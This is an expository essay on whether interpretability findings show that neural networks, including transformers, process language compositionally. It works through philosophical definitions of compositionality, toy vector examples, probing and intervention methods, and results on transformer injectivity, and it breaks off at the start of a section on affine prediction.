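# Whether interpretability evidence shows compositional processing in neural networks

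## Compositionality, neural networks and the evidence from inside them

Compositionality is the principle that the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its parts determine the meaning of the whole. Philosophers and linguists use it to explain how people understand sentences they have never met before. Since the 1980s it has also been central to a dispute about artificial neural networks, computer systems that learn from examples by adjusting large arrays of numbers. Researchers can now look inside these networks, and they often find that the internal representation of a phrase changes in a regular way when one of its words changes. This regularity is not enough to show that the network builds the phrase out of the words, as an example from a very small language illustrates.

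The philosopher Gareth Evans used a language with ten names and ten predicates in an argument about what speakers know. The names and predicates combine to form 100 sentences, such as "Ann sleeps", "Ann sings" and "Bill sleeps". As Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024) explain in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, two accounts cover the whole language: a compositional one, and one with 100 separate axioms that each give the meaning of a single sentence.

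Two networks could process this language differently. The table network stores 100 vectors (lists of numbers), one for each sentence, and when it receives "Ann sleeps" it retrieves the vector for that sentence. The combining network stores 20 vectors, one for each word, and adds the vectors for "Ann" and "sleeps". If an engineer runs the combining network on all 100 sentences and copies the results into the table, both networks will produce the same vector for every sentence, though by different methods. Any later stage that works from that vector will then give the same output for both networks.

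Replacing "Ann" with "Bill" shifts the final sentence vector by the same amount whether the predicate is "sleeps" or "sings". This is co-variation, a measured regularity in how whole representations change when part representations change. It is just as exact in the table network as in the combining network, even though the table network has no vector for "Ann", only ten vectors for sentences about her.

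### The principle and the facts behind it

A constituent is a part of a complex expression that the grammar treats as a unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) gives the example "Book thieves steal". One rule of grammar joins two nouns into the phrase "book thieves", and another joins that phrase to the verb. "Thieves steal" is therefore not a constituent here, although the two words are next to each other. Structure is the way the constituents fit together, and it matters because the same words can be combined in more than one way. In "big dogs and cats", "big" may apply to both the dogs and the cats or only to the dogs.

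Compositionality is the principle that the meanings of an expression's parts, together with their arrangement, determine the meaning of the whole. The strength of this claim depends on how "determine" is read. On the weakest reading, supervenience, two wholes can differ in meaning only if their parts differ in meaning or are arranged differently.

Two facts about speakers make the principle attractive. The first is productivity, the ability to understand a very large number of new expressions. An English speaker who has never met the word "lugubrious" needs an explanation of it, but needs none for "A book thief will steal a short book before a long book". The second is systematicity, which means that people who understand some sentences can generally also understand recombinations of their parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), pointed out that no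 native speaker can say in English that John loves the girl without being able to say that the girl loves John. They contrasted this with memorising an enormous phrase book, where one can learn any page without learning the rest. The table network is like a phrase book in this sense, because deleting the row for "Bill sings" would leave the other 99 sentences intact.

Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that the mind must have representations with constituent structure, and that neural networks do not have them by default. Their argument was more about explanation than performance. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) illustrates this with a language that has two terms, one relation and exactly four sentences. A plain list is probably the most efficient way to store it. But if every speaker turned out to know all four sentences, analyzing them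 into terms and a relation would explain why no one knew only three, and a list would not.

The arguments from productivity and systematicity are inferences to the best explanation, so they do not prove compositionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of chess notation. A player can follow any number of new games in it, yet "Nb5" alone does not specify which knight moved or from where; the player works that out from the earlier moves. On a natural view of what "Nb5" means, understanding the notation can be productive and systematic even though the notation is not compositional. The article also raises language models as a possible case. If they handle new sentences without compositional processing, the traditional arguments for compositionality lose some of their force.

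The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, following the philosopher Ryan Nefdt, distinguishes three kinds of compositionality. *Process* compositionality means that the system actually performs the computations that a compositional analysis describes. *State* compositionality is weaker and means that the result admits such an analysis, whatever produced it. *Outcome* compositionality concerns only inputs and outputs. The combining network has all three. The table network has only the state and outcome kinds, because its vectors break down neatly into a name part and a predicate part, but the network doesn't use that breakdown to retrieve them.

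### How a transformer turns words into vectors

Real language models are much harder to classify than these two networks. Most are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. Millière and Buckner (2026) describe the basic workings in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function and passes the outcome on. Training gradually changes the weights, over millions or billions of examples, to reduce a measure of error. A language model's basic training task is to predict the next piece of a text.

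Those pieces are tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words. The model holds a large matrix with one row for each token in its vocabulary, and a token's row is its embedding. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey, describes how the model begins by retrieving the embedding of each token in the input. A transformer therefore looks up single words the way the table network looks up sentences. This does not count against compositionality, because the dispute is about what happens after retrieval. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that the phrase book is a fair picture of how people learn vocabulary, since knowing "cat" is no help with "deciduous conifer".

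The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. The vector of activations at one layer and one position in the input is called a hidden state. At the start, the hidden state for "sleeps" in "Ann sleeps" contains no information about "Ann". Each layer adds to the hidden state in two steps. Attention brings in information from other positions, and a small network called a multi-layer perceptron transforms the vector at each position separately.

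Attention works through components called heads, many of which run side by side in each layer. A head multiplies every hidden state by three learned matrices to produce three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update one position, the head compares that position's query with the keys of the available positions, taking the dot product in each case (multiply matching entries, then add up). The better the match, the more of that position's value the head passes along. Russin and colleagues give the standard formula:

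Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V collect the queries, keys and values, d is the dimension of the vectors, and softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one. If the weights at "sleeps" were 0.7 for "Ann" and 0.3 for "sleeps" itself, the head would output 0.7 times the value from "Ann" plus 0.3 times the value from "sleeps".

In models that generate text from left to right, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes. The hidden state at the last word of a phrase is therefore the only one in the phrase that can contain information about all of it. Researchers often use this hidden state to represent the whole phrase and compare it with representations of the parts, such as the vectors for the individual words.

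The transformer's architecture allows this mixing but does not guarantee that the model works like the combining network. Training determines what the queries, keys and values pick out. A unit in a later layer might respond only to "Ann" and "sleeps" together, which would make it equivalent to one row in a table. Russin and colleagues note that transformers have no explicit rules and no built-in sensitivity to constituent structure. A large model could combine parts in some cases and rely on stored combinations in others.

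To compare representations, researchers treat each vector as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the vector has numbers. They can then measure how far apart two points are, or in what direction one lies from the other. Two dimensions are enough for an illustration. Let the combining network store (1, 2) for "Ann", (3, 1) for "Bill", (0, 4) for "sleeps" and (5, 0) for "sings". Adding the words gives these sentence vectors:

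| | sleeps | sings |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | (1, 6) | (6, 2) |
| Bill | (3, 5) | (8, 1) |

Going from Ann to Bill moves the point by (2, −1) in both columns, so the four sentences form a parallelogram. Interpretability researchers look for such regular shapes in real hidden states, which usually have thousands of dimensions. The table network would produce the same parallelogram from four stored rows.

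### Behaviour, reading and intervention

Evidence about how a network handles complex expressions comes from its behaviour on new combinations, the information researchers can read from its hidden states, and the effects of changing those states.

Behavioural tests check whether a network can handle combinations of familiar parts that the experimenter left out of training. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni set the pattern in 2018 with SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands such as "walk twice" that a network must translate into sequences of actions. In one test, the training data included the verb "jump" only on its own, alongside many longer commands with other verbs. A learner that had worked out what "twice" contributes should manage "jump twice". Russin and colleagues report that the networks of the time were nearly perfect when Lake and Baroni divided the commands into training and test sets at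 random, but the recurrent networks in the original study got only about 1.2% of the held-out "jump" commands right. Transformers later showed a similar drop. The random division turned out to be an easy test. In *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025), Vegner, de Souza and colleagues point out that even with 98% of the data withheld, each test command without a conjunction still appeared in training about eight times on average.

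A network that answers correctly on held-out combinations cannot be working as a bare lookup table, which has no entry for a combination it never stored. Such success does not show that the network's processing is compositional. Other researchers soon showed that simple modelling tricks were enough for good results on SCAN.

Scores can also mislead in the opposite direction, as they did with COGS, a 2020 benchmark in which a network translates English sentences into logical formulas. The training data might include "Noah ate the cake on the plate", where "on the plate" modifies an object, and the test would use "The cake on the table burned", where a similar phrase modifies the subject. Standard transformers failed almost completely on new structures like this one. A revised version, ReCOGS, changed the format of the formulas but not their meanings. It removed irrelevant output tokens and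 broke an accidental link between a word's position in the sentence and the number of its variable in the formula. The same models did much better on this version. Vegner and colleagues conclude that neither success nor failure on COGS reveals much about whether a model has systematic representations.

How much this matters depends on the question. Russin and colleagues think behaviour is the right evidence for whether networks can generalise as people do, and would look inside mainly to decide whether a successful network merely implements a classical symbol system. Vegner and colleagues insist that anyone who claims to answer Fodor and Pylyshyn must examine the representations. Vegner and colleagues have the better case on the narrower question of how a network reaches its result, as the 100-sentence language shows. Once a network has learned all 100 sentences, no held-out combinations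 remain to test. An experimenter could introduce an eleventh name in a single sentence, "Zoe sleeps", and then try "Zoe sings", but the outcome would depend on how the network learns as well as on how it processes what it already knows.

Researchers usually read information from hidden states with a probe, a simple model trained to predict some property from those states. Millière and Buckner give the example of subject–verb agreement. After "The keys to the cabinet", a competent model should prefer "are" to "is", although the nearest noun is singular. A researcher collects hidden states from many sentences whose subjects are known to be singular or plural, trains a probe to tell the two apart, and tests it on new sentences. High accuracy means that the hidden states carry that information.

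A probe can recover a property that the network does not use. Vegner and colleagues cite work in which probes recovered properties that were irrelevant to the task or that the experimenters had added to the input as random noise. They also describe how Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on a task built from recombinable hidden variables. The variables could be read from the model's activations, yet the model failed to use them on combinations outside its training range. A probe also cannot distinguish the two small networks, since their sentence vectors are identical and it would recover the name "Ann" equally well from both.

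Researchers can test whether a model uses a piece of information by intervening, which means changing a hidden state or a weight to see what the change causes. When researchers erased the information about singular and plural from a model's activations, its subject–verb agreement got worse, which is good evidence that the model had relied on that information. A stricter test tries to correct an error. Suppose the model gives a singular subject a plural verb, and the probe also decodes "plural" from the hidden state. The researcher shifts the state towards "singular" and changes nothing else. If the model now produces the correct verb, the wrong internal value probably caused the mistake.

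Where an experimenter intervenes also matters. Replacing the "Ann" part of a finished sentence vector with the "Bill" part changes the output of the table network and the combining network in the same way. This shows that later stages use the information about the name, but not how that information got into the vector.

Interventions can also mislead if the altered state is unlike anything the network produces in normal operation, or if the change affects the output by an unintended route. Cao and Wang (2026), in *A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity*, measured how often such problems lead to false conclusions. They assembled 41 cases from T5, a family of fairly small transformers, in which they already knew whether a given internal signal caused the behaviour. In 34 of them it did not. Assuming that the network uses every readable signal gave the wrong answer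 in 13 of those 34 cases, and relying on interventions without validity checks gave the wrong answer in 7. Their full procedure compares each intervention with matched controls, such as the same change applied to the wrong grammatical role, and rejects effects that depend on unrealistic states. It made one false causal claim, recognised all 7 genuine causes, and withheld judgement on 6 of the 41 cases. The method can only assess an explanation that somebody has already proposed, and Cao and Wang have tried it only on T5 models and artificial sentences.

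## Supervenience and the stronger senses of "determined by the parts"

Any claim that a network builds phrases out of words presupposes some view of what it means for parts to determine a whole. Philosophers of language have distinguished several such views, ranging from claims only about a pattern among meanings to claims about what happens inside a speaker's head. A researcher can easily argue for a weaker claim and then draw conclusions that only a stronger one would support.

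Below, m(e) is the meaning of an expression e. For these definitions, meanings can be anything, as long as we can tell when two of them are the same. They could be ideas, truth values, or the vectors that the two small networks assign to "Ann sleeps" and its neighbours.

### Swapping synonyms

If the parts determine the whole, replacing a part with a synonym should not change what the whole means:

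if m(u) = m(t), then m(s[u]) = m(s[t])

Here s[u] is an expression that contains u, and s[t] is the same expression with t in place of u. Both must be meaningful. "Pediatrician" and "child doctor" mean the same, so "Fred is a pediatrician" and "Fred is a child doctor" should too. The replaced item must be a constituent of the larger expression. In an example from Peter Geach, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "Plato was bald" means the same as "Baldness was an attribute of Plato", but replacing the first with the second in "The philosopher whose most eminent pupil was Plato was bald" produces nonsense, because "Plato was bald" is not a constituent of that sentence.

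A language can pass this test even if its words combine very irregularly. A male cat is both male and a cat, but white wine is not white in the way that white paper is. Some theorists have taken phrases like "white wine" as evidence against compositionality. Westerståhl replies in *Questions about Compositionality* that the only evidence against it would be a complex expression whose meaning changes when a synonym replaces one of its parts. The parts of "white wine" may still determine its meaning through a rule that applies only to them.

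A language with no synonyms passes the test automatically, as Peter Pagin and Dag Westerståhl point out in a survey article also titled *Compositionality*. Suppose the ten names and ten predicates of the 100-sentence language all differ in meaning. An engineer could fill the table network's rows with random vectors, and the network would still pass because there would be no synonyms to exchange.

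### Supervenience

Supervenience, the weakest reading of "determine", comes in two strengths. Let c(e) be the structure of an expression together with the meanings of its parts. Weak supervenience concerns one language at a time:

for any e and e′ in the same language, if c(e) = c(e′), then m(e) = m(e′)

Strong supervenience also covers pairs of expressions from different languages, L and L′:

for any e in L and e′ in L′, if c(e) = c(e′), then m(e) = m(e′)

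The four-sentence table from the previous section can illustrate both. Swapping two of its entries gives a second table, in which "Ann sleeps" has the vector (6, 2) and "Ann sings" has (1, 6), but the words keep their old meanings. Weak supervenience holds within each table, because no two sentences have the same parts. Strong supervenience fails, because "Ann sleeps" has the same parts and structure in both tables but a different vector in each.

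The exchange also destroys the parallelogram, because going from Ann to Bill now moves the point by (−3, 3) with "sleeps" and by (7, −5) with "sings". Co-variation thus requires the differences between wholes to follow a regular pattern, whereas supervenience only rules out differences that have no source in the parts. A fixed network satisfies a version of weak supervenience almost automatically, since it turns the same tokens in the same order into the same hidden states.

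The principle also has a local version, on which only the immediate constituents and the rule that joins them count, and a global version, on which everything down to the single words counts. In a 2005 encyclopedia entry, Zoltán Szabó separates the two with an example about belief. Suppose the meaning of a sentence is the set of possible situations in which it is true. All logical truths then have the same meaning, since they are true in every situation. Yet Rudolf may believe one logical truth and not another, so "Rudolf believes that" followed by each can give a true sentence and a false one. This violates the local version but not necessarily the global one, because the two logical truths may differ in their words or internal structure.

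### A function for each rule of grammar

Textbooks usually define compositionality in terms of functions. Let F be a rule of grammar that builds one expression out of k smaller ones. The language is compositional if for every such rule there is a function G on meanings such that

m(F(e₁, …, eₖ)) = G(m(e₁), …, m(eₖ))

whenever the expression on the left is meaningful. In "Ann sleeps", F puts a name before a predicate. In the combining network, G is addition: G((1, 2), (0, 4)) = (1, 6). Mathematicians call a mapping with this property a homomorphism, and the philosopher Richard Montague introduced this way of stating compositionality in 1970.

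Pagin and Westerståhl show that the existence of functions like G is equivalent to the principle that substituting synonyms preserves meaning, as long as every part of a meaningful expression is itself meaningful. G therefore need not be an additional ingredient that does the combining. If G exists, synonyms give it the same inputs, so the output is the same. Conversely, if the substitution principle holds, we can construct G. Whenever F joins expressions with meanings m₁, …, mₖ into something meaningful, we can define G to return the meaning of the result for those inputs. This definition would fail only if other expressions with the same meanings produced a result with a different meaning, which the substitution principle excludes. The local form of weak supervenience supports the same construction.

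So G can be a bare list of results that were there already. For the table network, G is the table.

The condition that parts be meaningful matters. *The Case for Compositionality* (Szabó, 2008) recounts Bertrand Russell's view that phrases such as "an ambassador" have no meaning of their own, although sentences containing them are meaningful. If Russell was right, "an ambassador" has no synonyms to exchange, so the substitution principle cannot fail for it. But the phrase also has no meaning to give to G, so the functional version does not hold.

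### One function for every language

Szabó thinks all of this is too weak to count as "determined". When people say that height is a function of age, they usually mean more than that some mathematical function pairs ages with heights. His argument dates from the 2000 paper *Compositionality as Supervenience*, and its best-known example is Crypto-English.

Crypto-English, an example described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, has the same words as English, with the same meanings, and the same grammar, but two sentences have traded meanings. "Elephants are grey" means that Julius Caesar conquered Gaul, and "Julius Caesar conquered Gaul" means that elephants are grey. Any sentence synonymous with either one changes along with it. If English passes the substitution test, so does Crypto-English, because sentences that meant the same before the trade still mean the same after it. It then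 has a G of its own for every rule of grammar, so weak supervenience holds in it. Yet the words of "Elephants are grey" and their arrangement can hardly determine what the sentence means in Crypto-English, because the same words in the same arrangement mean something else in English.

In Szabó's other example, one sentence of a language comes to mean something completely different, and nobody can find any change in the grammar. Szabó expects that people would assume some word in the sentence had also changed its meaning. Weak supervenience gives them no reason to assume this, since the language could satisfy it with one function before the change and a different one afterwards.

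He concludes that one function must serve all possible human languages:

m_L(F(e₁, …, eₖ)) = G(m_L(e₁), …, m_L(eₖ)), with the same G for F in every language L

This is strong supervenience stated in terms of functions, and the earlier construction shows that the two formulations are equivalent. Strong supervenience entails weak supervenience, but Crypto-English shows that the converse fails. Szabó accepts that English and a language like Crypto-English cannot both be possible human languages, because nobody could learn the second as a first language in the ordinary way. A learner would have to acquire English and then a special translation rule.

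The philosopher Toby Napoletano objected in 2015 that this reading defeats the purpose of the principle. The main reason to believe in compositionality is that it helps explain how people acquire their languages, and Napoletano argues that Szabó's reading makes this explanation circular. A possible human language is, roughly, one that people can acquire. If whether a language is compositional depends partly on which languages people can acquire, then compositionality does not explain why people can acquire them. Napoletano therefore prefers weak supervenience, even if Szabó's reading fits intuitions about particular languages better.

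A defender of Szabó could answer that Crypto-English is not a possible human language because human brains have a fixed stock of ways to combine meanings. That would remove the circularity, but the fixed stock would then be the explanation, and strong supervenience would be one of its effects.

### How to make any language compositional

The definitions so far take the grammar and the meanings as given. A theorist who is free to choose both can make any language compositional, and there are three well-known ways to do it.

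Theo Janssen changes the grammar. In 1983 he proved that, for any assignment of meanings to a set of expressions that a computer could list, there are grammatical operations that make the assignment compositional. An example from *Independently generated languages* shows how trivial a grammar can be. All the pairs of an expression and its meaning in an infinite language are numbered, and a single rule leads from each pair to the next, starting with the first. That rule generates exactly the right language but has nothing to do with nouns, verbs or any other recognisable structure. Westerståhl (1998) similarly objects, in *On Mathematical Proofs of the Vacuity of Compositionality*, that the proof of Janssen's theorem preserves none of the language's original structure. Janssen himself regards compositionality as a method for designing a syntax and semantics, not as a restriction that observation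 could verify.

Paul Horwich chooses convenient meanings for complex expressions. He treats the meaning of a sentence as its grammatical tree with the meanings of the words at the tips. The meaning of "Dogs bark" is then what results from putting DOG and BARK into that structure. Whatever the words mean, their meanings and the structure determine the sentence's meaning. Pagin and Westerståhl reply that this view of meaning is far from trivial. It implies that sentences with different structures never mean the same, so "John loves Susan" and "Susan is loved by John" could not be synonymous.

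The third method changes the meanings of the parts as well. Zadrozny, in *From compositional to systematic semantics*, starts with any set of strings, an operation "." that joins them, and any assignment m of meanings. He proves that there is a new assignment μ, whose values are all functions, such that

μ(s.t) = μ(s)(μ(t)) and μ(s)(s) = m(s)

The first equation means that applying the new meaning of s to the new meaning of t gives the new meaning of the whole. The second means that applying μ(s) to the string s itself gives the old meaning of s.

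A language with three strings, cut down from one of Zadrozny's examples, is enough to see how this works. The strings are "high", "seas" and "high.seas", and their old meanings are TALL, BODIES OF WATER and OPEN OCEAN. The idiom's meaning doesn't follow from the ordinary meaning of "high". Mathematically, a function is a set of pairs, each consisting of an input and its output. Zadrozny gives each string one pair that records its old meaning and one further pair for every string that can follow it:

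μ(seas) = {⟨seas, BODIES OF WATER⟩}

μ(high.seas) = {⟨high.seas, OPEN OCEAN⟩}

μ(high) = {⟨high, TALL⟩, ⟨μ(seas), μ(high.seas)⟩}

Looking up μ(seas) in μ(high) gives μ(high.seas), as the first equation requires. Looking up the string "high.seas" in μ(high.seas) gives OPEN OCEAN, as the second requires. The idiom is now formally compositional because the new meaning of "high" includes an entry that contains OPEN OCEAN.

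The same recipe also removes outright failures of substitution. For example, we could add the string "oceans", with the same old meaning as "seas", and let "high.oceans" mean ROUGH WATER. Under the old meanings, replacing "seas" with "oceans" after "high" changes the meaning of the whole. Under the new meanings, μ(oceans) is {⟨oceans, BODIES OF WATER⟩}, which differs from μ(seas) because the spelling differs. The two words are therefore no longer synonyms, and μ(high) can have a separate entry for each.

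Westerståhl gets the same effect much more simply, by defining the new meaning of each expression as the pair of the expression and its old meaning, m′(a) = ⟨a, m(a)⟩. No two expressions then share a meaning, so m′ is compositional, but we learn nothing about language from this.

Lappin and Zadrozny, in *Compositionality, Synonymy, and the Systematic Representation of Meaning*, defend the original theorem against the charge that it does not preserve synonymy. They offer a version in which expressions that can replace each other everywhere without any change of meaning receive the same new meaning. "Seas" and "oceans" in the example are not interchangeable, so no compositional assignment could treat them as synonyms. They argue that insisting the two words mean the same anyway adds a condition to the definition of compositionality. This is correct, but it helps Westerståhl's side more than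 theirs, because people who ask whether English is compositional are asking about the meanings that English expressions already have and are not free to change them.

Two constraints therefore restore content to the principle: an independently justified grammar, and independent judgements about which expressions, simple and complex, mean the same. For example, in one of Zadrozny's grammars, a numeral consists of a shorter numeral followed by a digit, and its value is ten times the shorter numeral's value, plus the digit. So 27 is 10 × 2 + 7. In another grammar, the digit comes first and the shorter numeral second. Zadrozny proves that no polynomial in the values of the two parts always gives the right value in this second grammar. No function of any kind does, because the grammar allows leading zeros. "7" and "07" both stand for seven, but putting a 2 in front gives 27 in one case and 207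 in the other. Both grammars produce the same numerals with the same values, so whether the notation is compositional depends here on how the grammar divides numerals into parts.

Some restrictions on G also add content. Requiring the new meanings to be computable does not, since Zadrozny shows that his construction preserves computability, but requiring G to be addition does. In the 100-sentence language, an unrestricted G can accommodate any 100 vectors. If every sentence vector must be the sum of a name vector and a predicate vector, 20 vectors have to account for all 100, and almost every way of filling the table fails. A researcher who finds that the vectors add up has therefore learned something substantial about their geometry. But the table network also passes this test, because the engineer copied its rows from a network that adds.

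### Computing meanings without compositionality

A function can exist even if nobody could ever work out its values. G is computable if there is a step-by-step procedure P that gives the right answer for every input:

P(m₁, …, mₖ) = G(m₁, …, mₖ)

Addition is computable, and so is any function with finitely many inputs, since a procedure can look up each answer in a list. But an infinite language can be compositional even if no procedure can compute its meanings. One example is a language whose names are the numerals and whose only predicate is "stops". Each computer program has a number, and "17 stops" is true if program 17 eventually finishes and false if it runs forever. If the meaning of a sentence is its truth value, there is a function from the number to the meaning of the sentence, so the language is compositional. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can compute this function.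 Requiring every language to use the same function would not make it computable, so strong supervenience does not guarantee computability either.

Nor does computability guarantee compositionality. "Brother" and "male sibling" are synonyms, but their quotations are not, because one names a single word and the other names two. Nothing could be easier than computing what a quotation refers to: remove the quotation marks. Pagin and Westerståhl explain that a procedure of this kind uses the expressions themselves as well as their meanings:

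m(F(e₁, …, eₖ)) = G(m(e₁), …, m(eₖ), e₁, …, eₖ)

Synonyms are still different expressions, so exchanging them inside a quotation can change its meaning. Pagin and Westerståhl add that quotation is compositional in an extended sense if a theory lets meanings vary with linguistic context.

This gap weakens the argument from productivity. People who understand a sentence they have never met must have some way to work out what it means. Stephen Schiffer, and later Pagin, noticed that this requires only that the meaning be computable. The computation could depend on which words occur in the sentence as well as on what they mean.

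Schiffer illustrated the point with a hearer called Harvey. Carmen utters "Some snow is white", and Harvey comes to believe that Carmen said that some snow is white. According to Schiffer, this requires only an inner mechanism that turns Harvey's mental representation of the sentence into his representation of what Carmen said, and no theory of what English sentences mean. Pagin and Westerståhl reply that the mechanism explains successful communication only if its input corresponds to the sentence Carmen uttered and its output to what that sentence means. Together, these correspondences amount to a computable assignment of meanings to sentences. This reply restores a role for sentence meanings, but it does not show that the assignment is compositional, and they reach the same verdict on nearly all the standard arguments for compositionality. They mention simplicity as a possible further reason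 for compositionality, since some compositional methods may let a hearer reach an interpretation in fewer steps.

People can understand new cases even where weak supervenience fails, as with the chess notation from the previous section. The line "Nb5" can represent moves by different knights from different squares in two games. If the meaning of a line is the move it represents, the line's meaning differs between the two games even though its parts and their arrangement are the same.

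The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to preserve compositionality here. One is to treat "N" as a word like "this", which picks out a particular knight on a particular occasion. The theorist then has to explain how context determines which knight. The other is to say that "Nb5" means only that some knight moves from somewhere to b5, which leaves the theorist to explain how readers work out the actual move. A similar choice arises for language models, whose hidden state at the end of a phrase can depend on everything earlier in the text. If the same phrase has different hidden states in two passages, a researcher can either count the earlier text among the parts or give up the claim that the phrase alone determines its representation.

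A calculation that uses only the parts may still group them differently from the grammar. Szabó's example is "five hundred eighty-two", whose grammatical constituents plausibly include "eighty-two" but not "fifty-eight". Yet the simplest way to find the number is to read from left to right, multiplying fifty-eight by ten and adding two. A speaker who did this would always get the right number without following the grammatical constituents.

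### What the system actually does

The strongest claim in this family concerns a process. When a system receives a complex expression, it first obtains the meanings of the parts and then produces the meaning of the whole from them:

e₁, …, eₖ → m(e₁), …, m(eₖ) → m(F(e₁, …, eₖ))

The combining network does this when it retrieves (1, 2) and (0, 4) and adds them to get (1, 6). Szabó calls the human version the psychologist's principle and distinguishes it from compositionality. If a language is compositional, a person with unlimited capacities could work out the meaning of every expression from its parts and structure, but it does not follow that anyone does. Szabó suspects that people may understand very common phrases as they understand idioms, without working through the parts each time.

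If a system always follows a fixed procedure of this kind, and uses only the parts and their arrangement, then its meanings are a computable function of the parts. This implies weak supervenience and the substitution of synonyms, but not that all systems share the same function. Given "2 3", one machine might add the numbers and return 5, while another multiplies them and returns 6, so no single function describes both. Conversely, a system's wholes can be a simple, computable function of their parts even if the system doesn't compute them that way, as the table network shows.

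Determination also has no direction. Szabó's example is Newton's second law. For an object of known mass, force and acceleration each determine the other. The same is true in the table network. A researcher can average the vectors for its ten "Ann" sentences, and do the same for each of the other names and each predicate. Adding a sentence's name and predicate averages, then subtracting the overall average once, recovers its row exactly. These name and predicate vectors determine the sentence vectors, but the researcher derived them from the sentence vectors. Whether constituents also cause the whole is a separate question.

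A thesis about processing therefore needs its own evidence. In *The Structure of Semantic Competence* (2015), Del Pinal defends such a thesis about people, that the human language faculty computes the meaning of a complex expression only from its structure and the meanings of its immediate constituents. This restricts the information available to the procedure, and he compares the restriction to the way some mental systems cannot use information from others. On his view, the restriction is an innate feature of the system that does the learning, not something children learn as they learn what "red" means.

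Del Pinal recognises that different procedures can pair the same sentences with the same meanings. A linguist who only wants to describe the pairs has no reason to prefer one procedure over another, but one who wants to know what speakers do can also use evidence about the brain and about how people acquire, revise and lose their language. Del Pinal's own argument uses acquisition. He argues that if the language faculty could use other information, children should pass through certain stages in which they try out rules that are not compositional, and they never seem to. The argument depends on which alternatives are considered, and Del Pinal claims only that most of the currently available ones make wrong predictions.

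His restriction also leaves room for a kind of lookup. A system could retrieve the meanings of "Ann" and "sleeps", then use the pair to find a stored answer. It would use only the immediate constituents and their structure, yet it would have a separate entry for every combination. No finite mind could store entries for an unlimited number of sentences, but a network that only has to learn 100 sentences could easily store one for each.

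## What it shows when a whole can be predicted from its parts

Researchers who find co-variation inside a network often conclude that the network builds phrases out of words. The reasoning has five steps:

1. When a part representation changes, the whole representation changes in a regular way.
2. There is therefore a composition function that takes the part representations and their arrangement and returns the whole representation.
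3. This function is simple, and it also gives the right result for held-out combinations.
4. The best explanation is that the network applies this function, or something close to it, to its part representations.
5. The network's processing is therefore compositional.

Almost every network has some function that predicts the whole from its parts, so the existence of one is not evidence of compositional processing. It is informative to find that the function is simple or that it works on held-out combinations, because an experiment can fail to show either. But both findings describe the results of the network's processing, and non-compositional processes might produce the same results.

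### Why supervenience is automatic

Take a transformer with fixed weights and no randomness in its computation. "Ann sleeps" enters as two embeddings in a certain order, and everything that follows is arithmetic on them. The hidden state at the last position of some layer is

h = T(e(Ann), e(sleeps))

where e gives a word's embedding and T stands for all the operations up to that layer. Two inputs with the same embeddings in the same order cannot produce different hidden states, so the whole representation supervenes on the embeddings and their order. This is already true before training, when the weights are random numbers. It also holds however T works, whether by adding vectors or by dedicating a separate unit to every sentence.

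The table network has no word embeddings, but we can assign each word a vector. If no two words get the same vector, the vectors determine the words, and the words determine the row. The row is therefore a function of vectors that the network never uses.

In practice, a part's representation is often the hidden state that a network produces when it reads the part alone. The same reasoning applies if different parts always have different hidden states. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, with probability one, any two different inputs to a transformer that generates text from left to right give different hidden states at their last token.

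The proof takes two different inputs and treats the squared distance between their final hidden states as a function of the network's weights. The operations in a transformer are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so this distance is either zero for all possible weights or zero only on a set so thin that a random draw has no chance of landing in it. The first case is ruled out because some weights separate the inputs, such as those that make the last position attend almost entirely to the first word on which the inputs differ. Random initial weights therefore give the two inputs different final states. Training preserves this difference because a step of gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights, cannot map a region with positive volume into the thin set. The theorem assumes smooth activation functions, a finite number of steps and step sizes below one.

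Nikolaou and colleagues also checked whether different texts ever produce the same hidden state in existing models. They compared the final hidden states of 100,000 texts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no matches, counting two states as equal if they were within one millionth of each other. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.620 apart at the last. The main exception is artificial. If someone gives two tokens exactly the same embedding, inputs that differ only in those tokens will have the same hidden state.

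Given this result, exact supervenience rules nothing out. Only a pair of different wholes whose parts have identical representations in the same arrangement could violate it, and no such pair exists if no two parts have identical representations. A language without synonyms passes the substitution test for the same reason. "Pediatrician" and "child doctor" may well have similar hidden states, but exact supervenience places no condition on parts that are merely similar.

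The parts can also be recovered from the whole. Nikolaou and colleagues devised an algorithm that reconstructs the input from the hidden states at every position of one layer. It recovered 100 texts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 Small without error. They see this as good for interpretability, because when a probe fails, missing information cannot be the reason. But it also means that a phrase's hidden state will contain information about its words whether or not the network combined them systematically.

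### Fitting a composition function

An unrestricted composition function can be a bare list of results, as the previous section showed, so an informative test has to restrict it. Addition is the simplest restriction. Suppose the combining network also stores (2, 5) for a third name, "Cora", and (1, 1) for a third predicate, "swims". The sentence vectors are now:

| | sleeps | sings | swims |
|---|---|---|---|
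| Ann | (1, 6) | (6, 2) | (2, 3) |
| Bill | (3, 5) | (8, 1) | (4, 2) |
| Cora | (2, 9) | (7, 5) | (3, 6) |

If we cover the entry for "Cora swims", we can predict it from the other eight. Adding "Ann swims" to "Cora sleeps" and subtracting "Ann sleeps" gives (2, 9) + (2, 3) − (1, 6) = (3, 6). Using "Bill" and "sings" in place of "Ann" and "sleeps" gives the same answer. This prediction could have failed. If we exchanged the entries for "Ann sleeps" and "Ann sings", as in the previous section, the first calculation would give (−2, 10) instead.

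Affine prediction is more flexible. It estimates the whole w from part vectors u and v as

w ≈ Au + Bv + c

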